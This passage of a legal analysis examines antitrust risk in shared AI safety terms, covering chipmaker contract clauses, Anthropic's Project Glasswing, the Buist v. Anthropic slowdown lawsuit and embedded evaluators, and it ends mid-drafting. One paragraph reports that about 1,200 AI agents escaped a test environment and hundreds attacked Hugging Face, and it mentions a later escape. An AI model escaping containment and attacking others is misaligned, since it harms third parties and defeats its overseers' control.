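The figures are different for a cap on training. Suppose that accepting the cap alone would cost B 2,500, because rivals would build much better models. If all five accepted, B would save 400, because it could spend less on keeping up with them. With the same private benefit of 30, B would refuse to go first even under threat of losing 2,000, but it would gain 430 from a cap that applied to everybody.

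The testing clause gives B no such motive, because even if all five labs accept it, B is 10 worse off than without the clause. With the cap, B is better off than before as long as its rivals are bound too, which is also what members of a cartel want. The labs' signatures would then be much stronger evidence of an agreement, and the agreement would be of a more dangerous kind. Of all the changes a supplier could make to the content of the clause, the cap probably adds the most risk.

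### The supplier's own reasons

A chipmaker would tell the court that it wanted the clause for its own protection, perhaps because it feared lawsuits, damage to its reputation or trouble with the government. Such reasons can be convincing. Government pressure, for example, is enough to explain the timing of Nvidia's location requirement. Nvidia announced it two weeks after the Commerce Department issued its new rule, and just before the company's chief executive was due to answer questions in Congress about how its chips had reached China.

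Export law would be a weaker justification for a testing clause. The new rule covers who gets access to computing power, so a chipmaker cannot cite it as a reason to test models made by American labs for American customers. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had previously advised that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its export rules. If a court struck the rule down, suppliers that kept its terms would need another reason for them.

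The fear of lawsuits is reasonable but needs some support. Nvidia's software licence already makes customers defend the company against claims arising from products they build with the software, so a plaintiff could ask why Nvidia needed a safety clause as well. Nvidia could credibly answer that the licence usually limits what a customer must pay to roughly what Nvidia received for the product over the previous year. That would hardly cover a serious accident, so preventing the accident is worth more to the supplier than a right to compensation.

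The supplier's reasons, however good, explain why it offered the clause but not why the labs accepted it. Those reasons matter most when nothing else connects the labs, because the identical contracts then have a complete and innocent explanation.

The chipmaker could also say that uniform terms are normal, and it would usually be right. Negotiating safety terms separately with thousands of customers would be expensive, and a lab with weaker terms would have an advantage over the rest. Nvidia's ban on unlawful uses applies to everyone who uses the software, including businesses that do not compete with one another. A clause that appears only in the contracts of five rival labs looks more suspicious. But a safety clause about very large models will apply to few companies because few build them, and the chipmaker could show that this is the reason by setting a technical threshold that any customer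 might reach.

Uniform terms among competing suppliers raise a separate issue. Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony* reported that Nvidia planned to work across the industry to comply with the changing rules on cloud services. Companies can discuss how to obey a law, but if Nvidia and AMD agreed to sell only to labs that accepted the same testing clause, they would have made a horizontal agreement themselves, and a plaintiff would not need to prove anything about the labs.

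### Suppliers that invest in the labs

A chipmaker that owns part of a lab may have other reasons for choosing a clause. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, xAI and the AI cloud provider CoreWeave. Jing worries that it could favour these companies over their competitors when chips are scarce, though she says no public evidence suggests that it has. She goes too far in saying that Nvidia's duty to its shareholders would require it to favour them. American courts give directors wide discretion over business decisions, and Nvidia might lose more by driving away other customers than it gained on its investments.

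The same conflict could affect a safety clause. A supplier might choose a test that the labs it has invested in already pass, or enforce the clause less strictly against them. Either would make its safety explanation less believable and give a lab that failed the test grounds to argue that the purpose was to exclude it. That argument would mainly support a claim against the supplier's own contracts, because favouring one lab over another does not suggest that the two labs had agreed with each other.

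Owning stakes in several competing labs could give a chipmaker a motive to support an agreement. A chipmaker that sells to all five labs but owns shares in none will usually profit if they compete to train larger models. If it owns large enough shares in most of them, it may gain more when they all spend less on competing. A cap on training would then benefit the chipmaker as an investor even though it reduced chip sales. The stakes would have to be large to outweigh the lost sales, and Nvidia's profit margins, which Jackson and Hogg put at over 70 per cent, make those sales very valuable.

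A lab that lost its chip supply for rejecting the clause might also sue for monopolisation under Section 2 of the Sherman Act. Jing explains that the Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing* decision (1985) allowed such a claim against a monopolist that stopped dealing with a competitor in order to exclude it. *Trinko* (2004) made these claims much harder to win, and a plaintiff must now generally show that the monopolist gave up profitable business for no reason except to harm competitors. A chipmaker that refused to supply any lab that lacked test results, including labs it had invested in, would have a strong defence.

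Cloud providers often compete with their customers. SpaceX has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing power in a $45 billion deal, but it also owns xAI, which makes a rival to Anthropic's models. Google and Microsoft both sell cloud services and develop models. A safety clause between such a provider and a lab is an agreement between two competitors, even if no other lab signs. Courts have usually treated such restrictions as vertical when a company imposes them as a supplier. That treatment is less certain if the clause delays the customer's next model while the provider remains free to release its own.

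## A frontier lab as the hub: Project Glasswing and terms passed to deployers

Anthropic sells its models to companies that also develop their own, so it can supply a company and compete with it at the same time. In April 2026, it gave a group of large companies a model that it would not sell to the public. Several of those companies compete with each other, and at least one competes directly with Anthropic.

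### Who got Claude Mythos Preview, and on what terms

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old. Anthropic decided not to release the model generally because it feared what attackers could do with it. It gave access to eleven named partners and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

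The partners were to use the model defensively, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, it would charge $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. Partners would also, "to the extent they're able, share information and best practices with each other".

About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries joined in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

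Ten days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, the successor model, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. Anthropic had to switch both off for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval.

Access has since become much wider. In August Anthropic let business customers scan their code with Mythos 5 through its product Claude Security. In October it opened applications for three levels of access, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Even individual researchers can apply for the lowest level. Anthropic said it would move Glasswing members to the highest, for which it and the US government review applicants together.

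### Drawing the wheel

Anthropic is the hub, and the partners are the spokes. Among the partners named at the launch, the main groups of competitors were:

| Market | Competing partners | Does Anthropic compete there? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | No, but all three resell its models |
| Operating systems and browsers | Apple, Google, Microsoft | No |
| Security products | CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco, Microsoft | Partly, through Claude Security |
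| AI chips | Nvidia, Broadcom | No |
| AI models | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Yes |

The other named partners were JPMorganChase, the only bank, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. According to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion*, Samsung and SK Hynix, which compete in memory chips, joined later.

A rim would be an agreement among the partners in one of these markets about how they compete. The defensive-use condition isn't a rim, because each partner makes that promise to Anthropic. But if CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks had each joined on condition that smaller security firms were kept out, and Anthropic had passed each company's assurances to the other, a court could well find a rim between them.

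The partners had little need for such assurances. Each got free use of an unusually capable model and gave up almost nothing, since breaking into other people's systems is already a crime. They were like the hypothetical Lab A, which would accept a testing clause whatever its rivals did. JPMorganChase's security chief, Pat Opet, said the bank would take a "rigorous, independent approach" to deciding how to proceed, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. This would help the bank show that it had made its own decision.

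Glasswing differs from most of the earlier cases because Anthropic has announced that the spokes deal with each other directly. Some of them may already have a horizontal agreement to share what they learn about security. A plaintiff would have to show that they had also agreed to something that reduced competition.

### When the hub competes with its spokes

Google makes the Gemini models, which compete with Anthropic's Claude. Google and Amazon are also shareholders, suppliers and resellers of Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. When Google accepts terms for using Mythos, it acts as a customer, but the contract is still between two competing developers.

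This hardly matters for most terms. A promise to use Mythos only for defence does not limit what Google can do with Gemini. If Anthropic had supplied Mythos on condition that Google delay its next model, the two companies would have made a horizontal agreement even if no other company took part. There is no public sign of such a condition.

Anthropic forbids customers from training AI models on Claude's output without permission, which limits one way for Google to improve Gemini. But Google can still train Gemini on anything else it may lawfully use, so a court would probably see the ban as ordinary protection for a supplier.

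The conflict with security companies is more practical, because Anthropic controls part of what these partners can sell while selling a security product itself. They need its separate approval for each service or product they offer customers that uses the expanded cyber access. Anthropic does not yet approve products that let customers give the model their own instructions.

Anthropic says it restricts direct access because a malicious user could steer the model towards an attack, which someone who receives only a suggested patch cannot do. It applies the same limit to its own product. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Claude Security customers get findings and suggested repairs but cannot instruct Mythos directly. This makes the safety explanation much more believable. It would be less believable if Anthropic lifted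 the limit for Claude Security before lifting it for its partners, or if it used its misuse-detection records to learn what those partners were building.

### Singh's case against Glasswing

Madhavi Singh, a competition scholar at Yale, warned soon after the launch that Glasswing could violate Section 1. Her ProMarket article, *The Antitrust Risks of Anthropic’s Project Glasswing and the ‘AI Avengers’* (2026), treats the project as clearly concerted action. She argues that its members exchange sensitive information in private and gain an advantage over companies they have shut out. She also suspects that Anthropic may have exaggerated the danger that is supposed to justify this conduct.

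Singh's starting premise is true: every access contract is an agreement, and so is any understanding among partners to share their methods. But this does not establish a boycott, which requires an agreement to exclude somebody. Singh also does not distinguish Anthropic's contracts with the partners from an agreement among the partners themselves.

#### Information exchange

Her argument about information is the strongest, because this is where competitors deal with each other directly. She is right that exchanging information can be unlawful even without price fixing, but whether it is depends on what the companies exchange. Anthropic describes partners sharing ways to find and repair flaws, which reveal much less about their commercial plans than the room bookings in the Atlantic City case.

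Some of this information is also no longer private. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company was offering other qualifying customers tools that the partners had built and shared. Cisco had published the specification for its own code-checking system.

The partners could still end up discussing riskier subjects. Software companies usually wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before disclosing it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out. If several companies use the same faulty code, one company's early announcement can expose the others' customers, so they have a good reason to agree on a date. Browser makers would have a much weaker reason to agree to hold back a new security feature until all of them could offer it. That would resemble the delay the Justice Department accused the carmakers of arranging in the smog case.

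#### Exclusion

Singh suggests that the partners' collective decision to exclude outsiders could count as a boycott. The harm she describes is plausible because Google could fix its browser while smaller rivals waited, and CrowdStrike got a model that smaller security firms could not use.

But she gives no evidence that the partners chose who could join. Anthropic says it selected organisations for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of those that joined in June, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its security requirements.

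The best reply to Singh is that one company owned the model and decided who could use it, for a security reason it stated publicly. *Colgate* protects that kind of choice. The 1970 decision on Wella's hair products is also a closer precedent than the boycott cases, because it too involved a single supplier.

The reply would fail if the partners had helped draw up the list to keep competitors out. It would also be weaker if Anthropic had promised them exclusivity, since a court could examine that promise under the rule of reason even without a rim. Anthropic said at the launch that it eventually wanted users to be able to deploy such models widely, and its later expansion is consistent with that. A small security firm could apply for Mythos in October, six months after the first partners got it. The firm may have lost customers in those months, but Section 1 offers no remedy when a supplier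 decides on its own to give someone else an advantage.

Singh could have put more weight on Anthropic's investors. Besides Amazon and Google, they include Microsoft, which committed up to $5 billion in November 2025, and Nvidia, which committed up to $10 billion that month, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. An excluded competitor might say that Anthropic had favoured its own shareholders. Such favouritism would cast doubt on Anthropic's motives but would not show that the shareholders had agreed with each other.

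#### Pretext

Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 as too dangerous, but that the large-scale harm OpenAI feared did not occur after the model's release. Hindustan Times also made the comparison with GPT-2 and added that scarcity could support a high price.

Evidence since then suggests the danger was real. By late May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview reported in open-source software and found that 90.6 per cent were genuine. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest version at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the price announced in April.

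Even if Anthropic had exaggerated the security risk, that would not prove that the partners agreed with one another. Anthropic's motive would matter more if a plaintiff sued it as a monopolist, or had already proved that the partners agreed to exclude someone. Even a sincere concern for security might not justify such an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because it protected public safety.

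Singh recommends asking the Justice Department for a business review letter and making sure that the partners' best practices do not become a barrier to other companies. The risk of such a barrier may grow because Anthropic has invited other AI companies to help set security standards for the industry. If the leading labs jointly decided which security firms should get access to their best models, a rejected firm would have a much stronger boycott claim than it has against Anthropic alone.

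### Usage policies and the customers' customers

Most of Anthropic's customers get its models on standard terms. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers businesses that build products on Claude, customers who buy it through cloud providers or other resellers, and the people who use the resulting products. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. Anthropic can slow or cut off access for users who break the rules.

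Suppose two competing companies sell tax-advice apps built on Claude. Anthropic's policy requires that a qualified person review the advice before a customer relies on it, and that the customer know AI helped produce it. The review adds to both companies' costs, and each is better off if the other must pay for it too. But neither has promised the other anything by accepting Anthropic's published terms. A court would view their acceptance of the terms differently if they had jointly asked Anthropic for the rule so that neither could offer cheaper, unreviewed advice.

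Switching to OpenAI would not entirely free them from the requirement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, require a licensed professional's involvement when an AI tool gives people tailored advice that needs a licence. The two labs' policies overlap in other ways too:

| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, producing or testing | No developing, procuring or using |
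| Hacking | No attacks without the system owner's permission | No malicious or abusive cyber activity |
| Training other models | No training on outputs without permission | No training of substitutes for OpenAI's models |
| Explicit general bans that the other lacks | Erotic chats; sustained, needless cruelty to its models | Real-money gambling; academic dishonesty |

The labs could easily have arrived at similar rules separately. Much of what they prohibit is illegal, and neither lab wants its model used in a bombing. The policies also have separate histories. OpenAI's change log goes back to February 2021, with an entry that month on tools for writing tweets and Instagram posts. Anthropic already had an *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) when OpenAI was using a later version of its own policy. When Anthropic added a section on hacking in 2025, it cited misuse described in its own threat report.

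Both labs also restricted their cyber models. OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to a TechCrunch headline quoted in AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI did so "after dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos". Since OpenAI publicly criticised the policy before copying it, it probably changed its mind rather than carried out a secret plan.

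A plaintiff might point out that the labs' current usage policies took effect eight days apart, while the labs were in contact about safety. That alone isn't much evidence, because the policies still differ and OpenAI described its training rule as a clarification of existing restrictions in *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026). It would be more suspicious if both labs adopted the same unusual wording, or stopped serving the same profitable customers without any new law or accident to explain it. A lab that stopped serving those customers alone would expect to lose them to the other.

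The ban on training protects each lab's investment whatever its rivals do, so each lab has reason to adopt it alone. If the labs agreed to refuse any customer that one of them had caught breaking the ban, that would be a collective refusal to deal and much harder to defend.

Resellers could cause a different problem. OpenAI requires prior approval for any platform that gives other companies direct access to its models, and it can turn a platform down for its own reasons. But if several approved platforms together asked OpenAI to reject a cheaper competitor, and OpenAI told them it had, the arrangement would resemble the one between General Motors and its dealers.

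### Compared with a chipmaker

Customers can usually replace an AI model more easily than a lab can replace Nvidia's chips. Open models, which anyone can download, are only about four months behind the leading closed ones, according to research by Epoch AI that Yeni Şafak cited. Mythos Preview was an exception at its launch, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

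A lab whose customers can leave has less power to harm competition through its terms, which helps it under the rule of reason. But if competing customers all accept an expensive condition they could have avoided by switching, their acceptance is harder to explain than a lab's acceptance of Nvidia's terms.

The number of customers also affects the risk of conspiracy. With five labs, each can follow what the other four do and may wait for their answers before giving its own. A company that builds an app on Claude may have hundreds of competitors and could hardly collect promises from all of them. Glasswing has about 200 members, but they include only three of the largest cloud providers and a handful of browser makers, so any conspiracy would more likely involve one of these small groups than the whole membership.

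Glasswing carries more risk from direct contact than a chipmaker's clause does. Labs that buy the same chips never need to discuss their contracts with each other, whereas Glasswing's partners are supposed to share what they learn. Anthropic did not name the organisations that joined in June, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* noted, so some may not know whether a competitor belongs, though those that share their methods will probably find out.

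If the three cloud providers used these contacts to agree on what to charge for security scans, they would have a horizontal agreement even if Anthropic carried no messages between them. Anthropic would not be liable just because it had introduced them. It would be at much greater legal risk if it had encouraged the agreement to protect its own sales, as Apple did when it urged Macmillan's chief executive to call his rivals.

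## Buist v. Anthropic: what a public slowdown call does to later supplier terms

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies agreed directly with each other to improve their models more slowly, so the plaintiffs don't need to prove that a hub connected the companies. The plaintiffs have gathered public statements by executives of rival labs about slowing down together. The case still matters to suppliers because anyone who later sues over a chipmaker's common safety clause could quote the same statements.

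### The claim and its progress in court

*Buist v. Anthropic, PBC* contains a single claim under Section 1 (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). The plaintiffs filed in federal court in the Northern District of California and want treble damages and an injunction. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They have not sued anyone as a hub. Google and SpaceX supply other labs with computing power, but the plaintiffs are suing them as developers of competing models.

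The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that any lab may slow down on its own for safety. They also don't object to the labs asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument from the engineers, that competition was too dangerous.

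The defendants' responses were due on 14 and 15 October, but news outlets had reported no answer or motion to dismiss by early December. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reported that SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed. The judge refused to separate it, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling did not decide whether the labs had agreed to anything. The court has scheduled a first case conference for 23 December.

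### The essay and the replies

The plaintiffs say that the labs' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Their complaint relies on press reports and public statements by named executives. It cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, as Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

The alleged offer is an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI was improving faster than anyone could make it safe, and proposed three steps:

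1. Each lab gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever other labs did.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

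He also wrote that a coordinated strategy would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The plaintiffs rely on the reference to commercial advantage because it suggests that a lab slowing down alone would lose business.

Within about an hour, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to bring in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to a standards body he had proposed in July. Two days later, Altman said AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be."

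In July, executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The plaintiffs also allege less public contact, saying that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since then.

### Compared with O'Donnell's letter

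The plaintiffs' account of offer and acceptance resembles *Interstate Circuit*, where eight film distributors received the same letter and adopted its terms.

| | Texas, 1934 | The labs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the proposal | A customer of all eight distributors | A competitor of the other three labs |
| What each firm knew | All eight names were on the letter | The essay and replies were public |
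| What the proposal asked for | A 25-cent minimum ticket price and no double features | Evaluators, common standards and limits that Amodei left to be worked out |
| Cost of acting alone | Losing the independent cinemas' business | Falling behind rivals, as the July statement implied |
| What the firms did next | Imposed the terms in the same four cities | OpenAI promised to adopt evaluators; no common slowdown has shown up in products |

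Justice Stone held that a distributor could join a conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to act together. The labs knew about Amodei's proposal, but it is less clear that he invited them to slow down immediately. He had written that some of the second step was "legally challenging", and Holland & Knight notes that a footnote mentioned government mediation or antitrust waivers. Only the first step was ready for another lab to accept, and a lab can let in evaluators without slowing down.

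The distributors also accepted precise terms and carried them out, so Stone could compare what they did in each city. Most plaintiffs in the earlier cases could show similar conduct but had little evidence of what the companies had said to each other, while the chatbot subscribers have plenty of statements but hardly any evidence of conduct. An agreement between competitors can violate Section 1 even if they never carry it out, so the statements could be enough if they amounted to commitments.

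It is doubtful that they did. An executive may want a rule that binds everyone but refuse to follow it until it does. Altman did not say in his reply how much OpenAI would slow down, when it would start or what it expected from the others. Musk's three words committed SpaceXAI to even less, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither man had fully endorsed the plan.

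Musk's next remark could hurt the defence, though. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If the labs agreed to withhold them, subscribers would lose just as much as they would if research slowed.

An airline case shows how a court might treat such statements. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that it had not introduced a fee for a first checked bag, mainly because Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, had not. Delta announced one within two weeks, and AirTran followed a week later. A federal judge let passengers pursue a conspiracy claim but eventually ruled for the airlines, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld that ruling in *Siegel v. Delta Air Lines* (2018). The labs' executives favoured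 acting together more openly than AirTran's chief executive did, but the airline passengers could at least point to two matching fees.

Amodei's apparent preference for legislation also helps the labs, because competitors are generally allowed to lobby together for a law that restricts them all. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* attacks his plan as benefiting established companies, but quotes him as writing that "the most effective method of pacing is via regulation". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a sequel in which Amodei asked for legislation that would include a speed limit on AI development. The sequel is less useful evidence of what he meant in September, because he published it after the lawsuit began.

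#### The remarks about a waiver

The plaintiffs also use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation, and the next day Lehane confirmed OpenAI's work with Anthropic and Google. In the plaintiffs' view, the labs knew they were taking an antitrust risk and went ahead anyway.

Asking for a waiver is poor evidence of guilt, because a careful company asks before it does something that may be unlawful. Going ahead without a waiver would be damaging if the labs had started coordinating their pace of development, but Altman was talking about something narrower. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as wanting to "begin the work of providing this confidence", after he referred to consistent safety requirements. That work could mean evaluators and shared safety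 research.

The working group is probably the greater danger to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If the case reaches discovery, the plaintiffs can ask what the group's members said about training plans and release dates. Levine's account of the complaint does not list SpaceXAI as a member of the group or a July signatory, so the claim against that company seems to rest mainly on Musk's posts.

### What the subscribers lost

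The plaintiffs say that subscribers pay partly for a steady supply of better models, and that a subscriber who pays the same price for slower improvement has suffered a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They do not claim that subscription prices rose.

Suppose the labs' agreement delays a new model from March to June. If a subscriber paying $20 a month would have valued the better model at an extra $5 a month, the delay costs that person $15. For ten million such subscribers, the loss is $150 million, or $450 million after trebling.

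These figures are invented, and the plaintiffs would struggle to produce real ones. They would have to prove that, under competition, the lab would have released the model in March and would not have charged more for it. A subscriber who paid $25 for the better model would have gained nothing. The labs could also argue that a model with fewer dangerous faults is a better product, even if it arrives later.

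The plaintiffs sued six days after the essay appeared. They concede that the alleged agreement has not yet affected the models on sale, but argue that it has already changed the labs' incentives to invest and release. That makes their request for an injunction stronger than their claim for damages, because a court can act to prevent a threatened injury.

Even if progress slows later, the agreement may not be the cause. In July about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an internal OpenAI research model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Holland & Knight reports that OpenAI then paused some training and its work on its next model, Astra. According to a late-September headline on Fortune's site, OpenAI paused again after another escape. OpenAI had good reason to pause both times, even without any promise from its rivals.

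Subscribers who bought directly from the labs have one advantage over the computer buyers in *Dickson*. They are direct purchasers, so *Illinois Brick* should not prevent them from claiming damages.

### A supplier's clause after September 2026

If a chipmaker now put the same cap on training compute into its contracts with all the leading labs, and they signed, a plaintiff would no longer need an economist to explain why a lab might want a cap only if its rivals had one too. The plaintiff could cite a statement, signed by executives of three labs in July, that came close to admitting this.

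The cap would also match part of Amodei's plan. According to Holland & Knight, he suggested that labs could limit training compute, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. A chipmaker or cloud provider is well placed to measure and limit training compute. The plaintiff could therefore argue that the labs wanted to restrain each other, could not safely sign a contract to do so, and let their supplier enforce the limit instead.

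The public statements would not be enough to prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. They show that some labs favoured a slowdown, but not that anyone asked the chipmaker for a cap or that one lab signed because the others would. The chipmaker may have read the published essay and agreed with it. A plaintiff would need evidence connecting the statements to the later supplier terms, such as a meeting between the chipmaker and the labs' working group, or a draft clause that the labs had discussed together.

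Many safety clauses have a more innocent explanation, because the events behind the essay also worried suppliers. After the attack on Hugging Face, a cloud provider would have an obvious reason to require every customer to keep its test agents off the open internet. The labs would have their own reasons to accept, and each would probably give up little by accepting alone.

Lawsuits can also push labs and suppliers in the same direction. On 12 November four non-profits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Four of the five are also defending a lawsuit that alleges they agreed to slow down. A supplier that feared being sued next might want stricter terms regardless of what its customers had said.

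These explanations fit a rule about isolating test agents much better than they fit a cap on training. In the earlier figures, Lab B would refuse to be the only lab accepting a cap, even if the chipmaker threatened to cut it off. A lab whose chief executive believes in slower progress might be more willing, but Amodei's own argument for coordination was that it would protect labs from losing commercially.

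The timing of a supplier's terms would also matter. A clause adopted before July 2026 could hardly be a response to the labs' statements. If the supplier introduced a cap just after discussing it with the labs, a court would have more reason to suspect that it was acting for them. Even if the judge dismisses *Buist*, a later plaintiff could use the public statements as evidence. If the case continues, the plaintiffs could subpoena a supplier's correspondence with the labs before anyone has sued the supplier.

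### Evaluators who work inside rival labs

The first step of Amodei's plan has already made METR another possible go-between. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models, and it now has agreements to work inside two direct competitors. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

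Holland & Knight points out that a lab can let in evaluators without coordinating with any competitor. Anthropic committed to doing so on its own, and OpenAI could lawfully copy it. But Amodei also called evaluators the key to verifying "any pacing commitments". A plaintiff would certainly quote this and compare the evaluators to Toys "R" Us, which monitored the toy makers on one another's behalf.

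Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, report incidents and check whether a lab keeps its safety promises. They could therefore learn when a lab plans to train or release its next model, which its rivals would want to know.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Removing training schedules from a report reduces the antitrust risk, though redactions may look bad for transparency. A lab that deliberately left its schedule in, knowing that its rivals would read it, could appear to be signalling to them.

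Private conversations are a greater risk than published reports. Suppose an Anthropic manager asks a METR evaluator whether OpenAI has resumed training, and the evaluator says OpenAI is still waiting. If Anthropic then delays its training because of the answer, METR has given it the kind of assurance that Goddu gave Hasbro about Mattel. An evaluator could give that assurance without intending to help either company commercially, particularly if the same person works at both labs.

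By contrast, METR could tell both labs which tests it uses and what result it considers dangerous. It would be describing its own work, as Coca-Cola described its enforcement policy to its distributors. METR could also tell Anthropic that one of Anthropic's models was unsafe and recommend a delay. It should be able to justify that advice from what it found at Anthropic, without relying on what OpenAI was about to do.

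## How suppliers can write and clear common safety terms

A chipmaker that wants one safety clause for every lab can follow the same rule as a careful evaluator, which is to judge each lab on its own conduct and not share what it learns with the other labs. Seven precautions follow from this rule and from the earlier cases. Each keeps the supplier from creating a fact that could help a plaintiff, but each also sacrifices some safety.

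| Precaution | Fact that a plaintiff would lack | Cost in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the clause alone and record why | Customers helped choose the rule, as in *Eturas* | The supplier may pick a worse test without the labs' joint advice |
| Make each signature unconditional | A lab signed only because its rivals would | A lab that fears losing business may refuse |
| Do not report who has signed | The supplier gave assurances like Cue's to the publishers | Labs cannot be sure that their rivals are bound |
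| Let each lab negotiate | Every lab accepted the same costly wording without bargaining | The strongest customers may get weaker terms |
| Keep each lab's data separate | The supplier pooled rivals' secrets, as the Atlantic City guests allege | The supplier may miss a danger that shows up only across several labs |
| Handle breaches without consulting rivals | The supplier relayed complaints, as Toys "R" Us did | A lab that reports a breach may never learn whether anyone fixed it |
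| Limit the clause to the hazard | The clause restricts output more than safety requires | New hazards may fall outside it |

The supplier has to follow these rules in practice, because careful memos will not help if its sales staff tell labs by phone which others have signed.

### Deciding alone

A supplier can set its terms alone and still talk to its customers. It can ask each lab separately how long a test takes or which tests catch dangerous behaviour. It should not ask what a lab would do if that lab's rivals accepted the clause. Separate interviews are a poor substitute for a joint meeting of the labs' best engineers, so the supplier may also want advice from academics and independent testers.

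Before approaching any lab, the supplier should write down the hazard, the evidence for it and the reasons for choosing this clause. Most usefully, it should also record what it would gain if only some of the labs signed. If the clause would still be worth having if two of the five labs didn't sign, a plaintiff will find it harder to argue that the plan needed everyone, as O'Donnell's plan did. If it would be worthless without them, the supplier has learned early that its legal problem is harder.

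Suppliers can check their draft terms against a list by Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, of features that he says should disqualify a collaboration from special protection. The list, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) quotes in comments to the antitrust agencies, includes restraints unrelated to the project's purpose, access rules that shut companies out for no technical or investment-based reason, and exchanges of sensitive information that the project does not need.

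### A risky clause and a safer one

Suppose a chipmaker is worried that new models could help people make biological weapons. An invented first draft might read:

> This condition takes effect when four of the five Frontier Customers have accepted it. Supplier will tell each Frontier Customer which others have accepted, and will report any breach and the action taken. No Frontier Customer may release a new model before the date Supplier sets after consulting all of them.

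A safer version would be:

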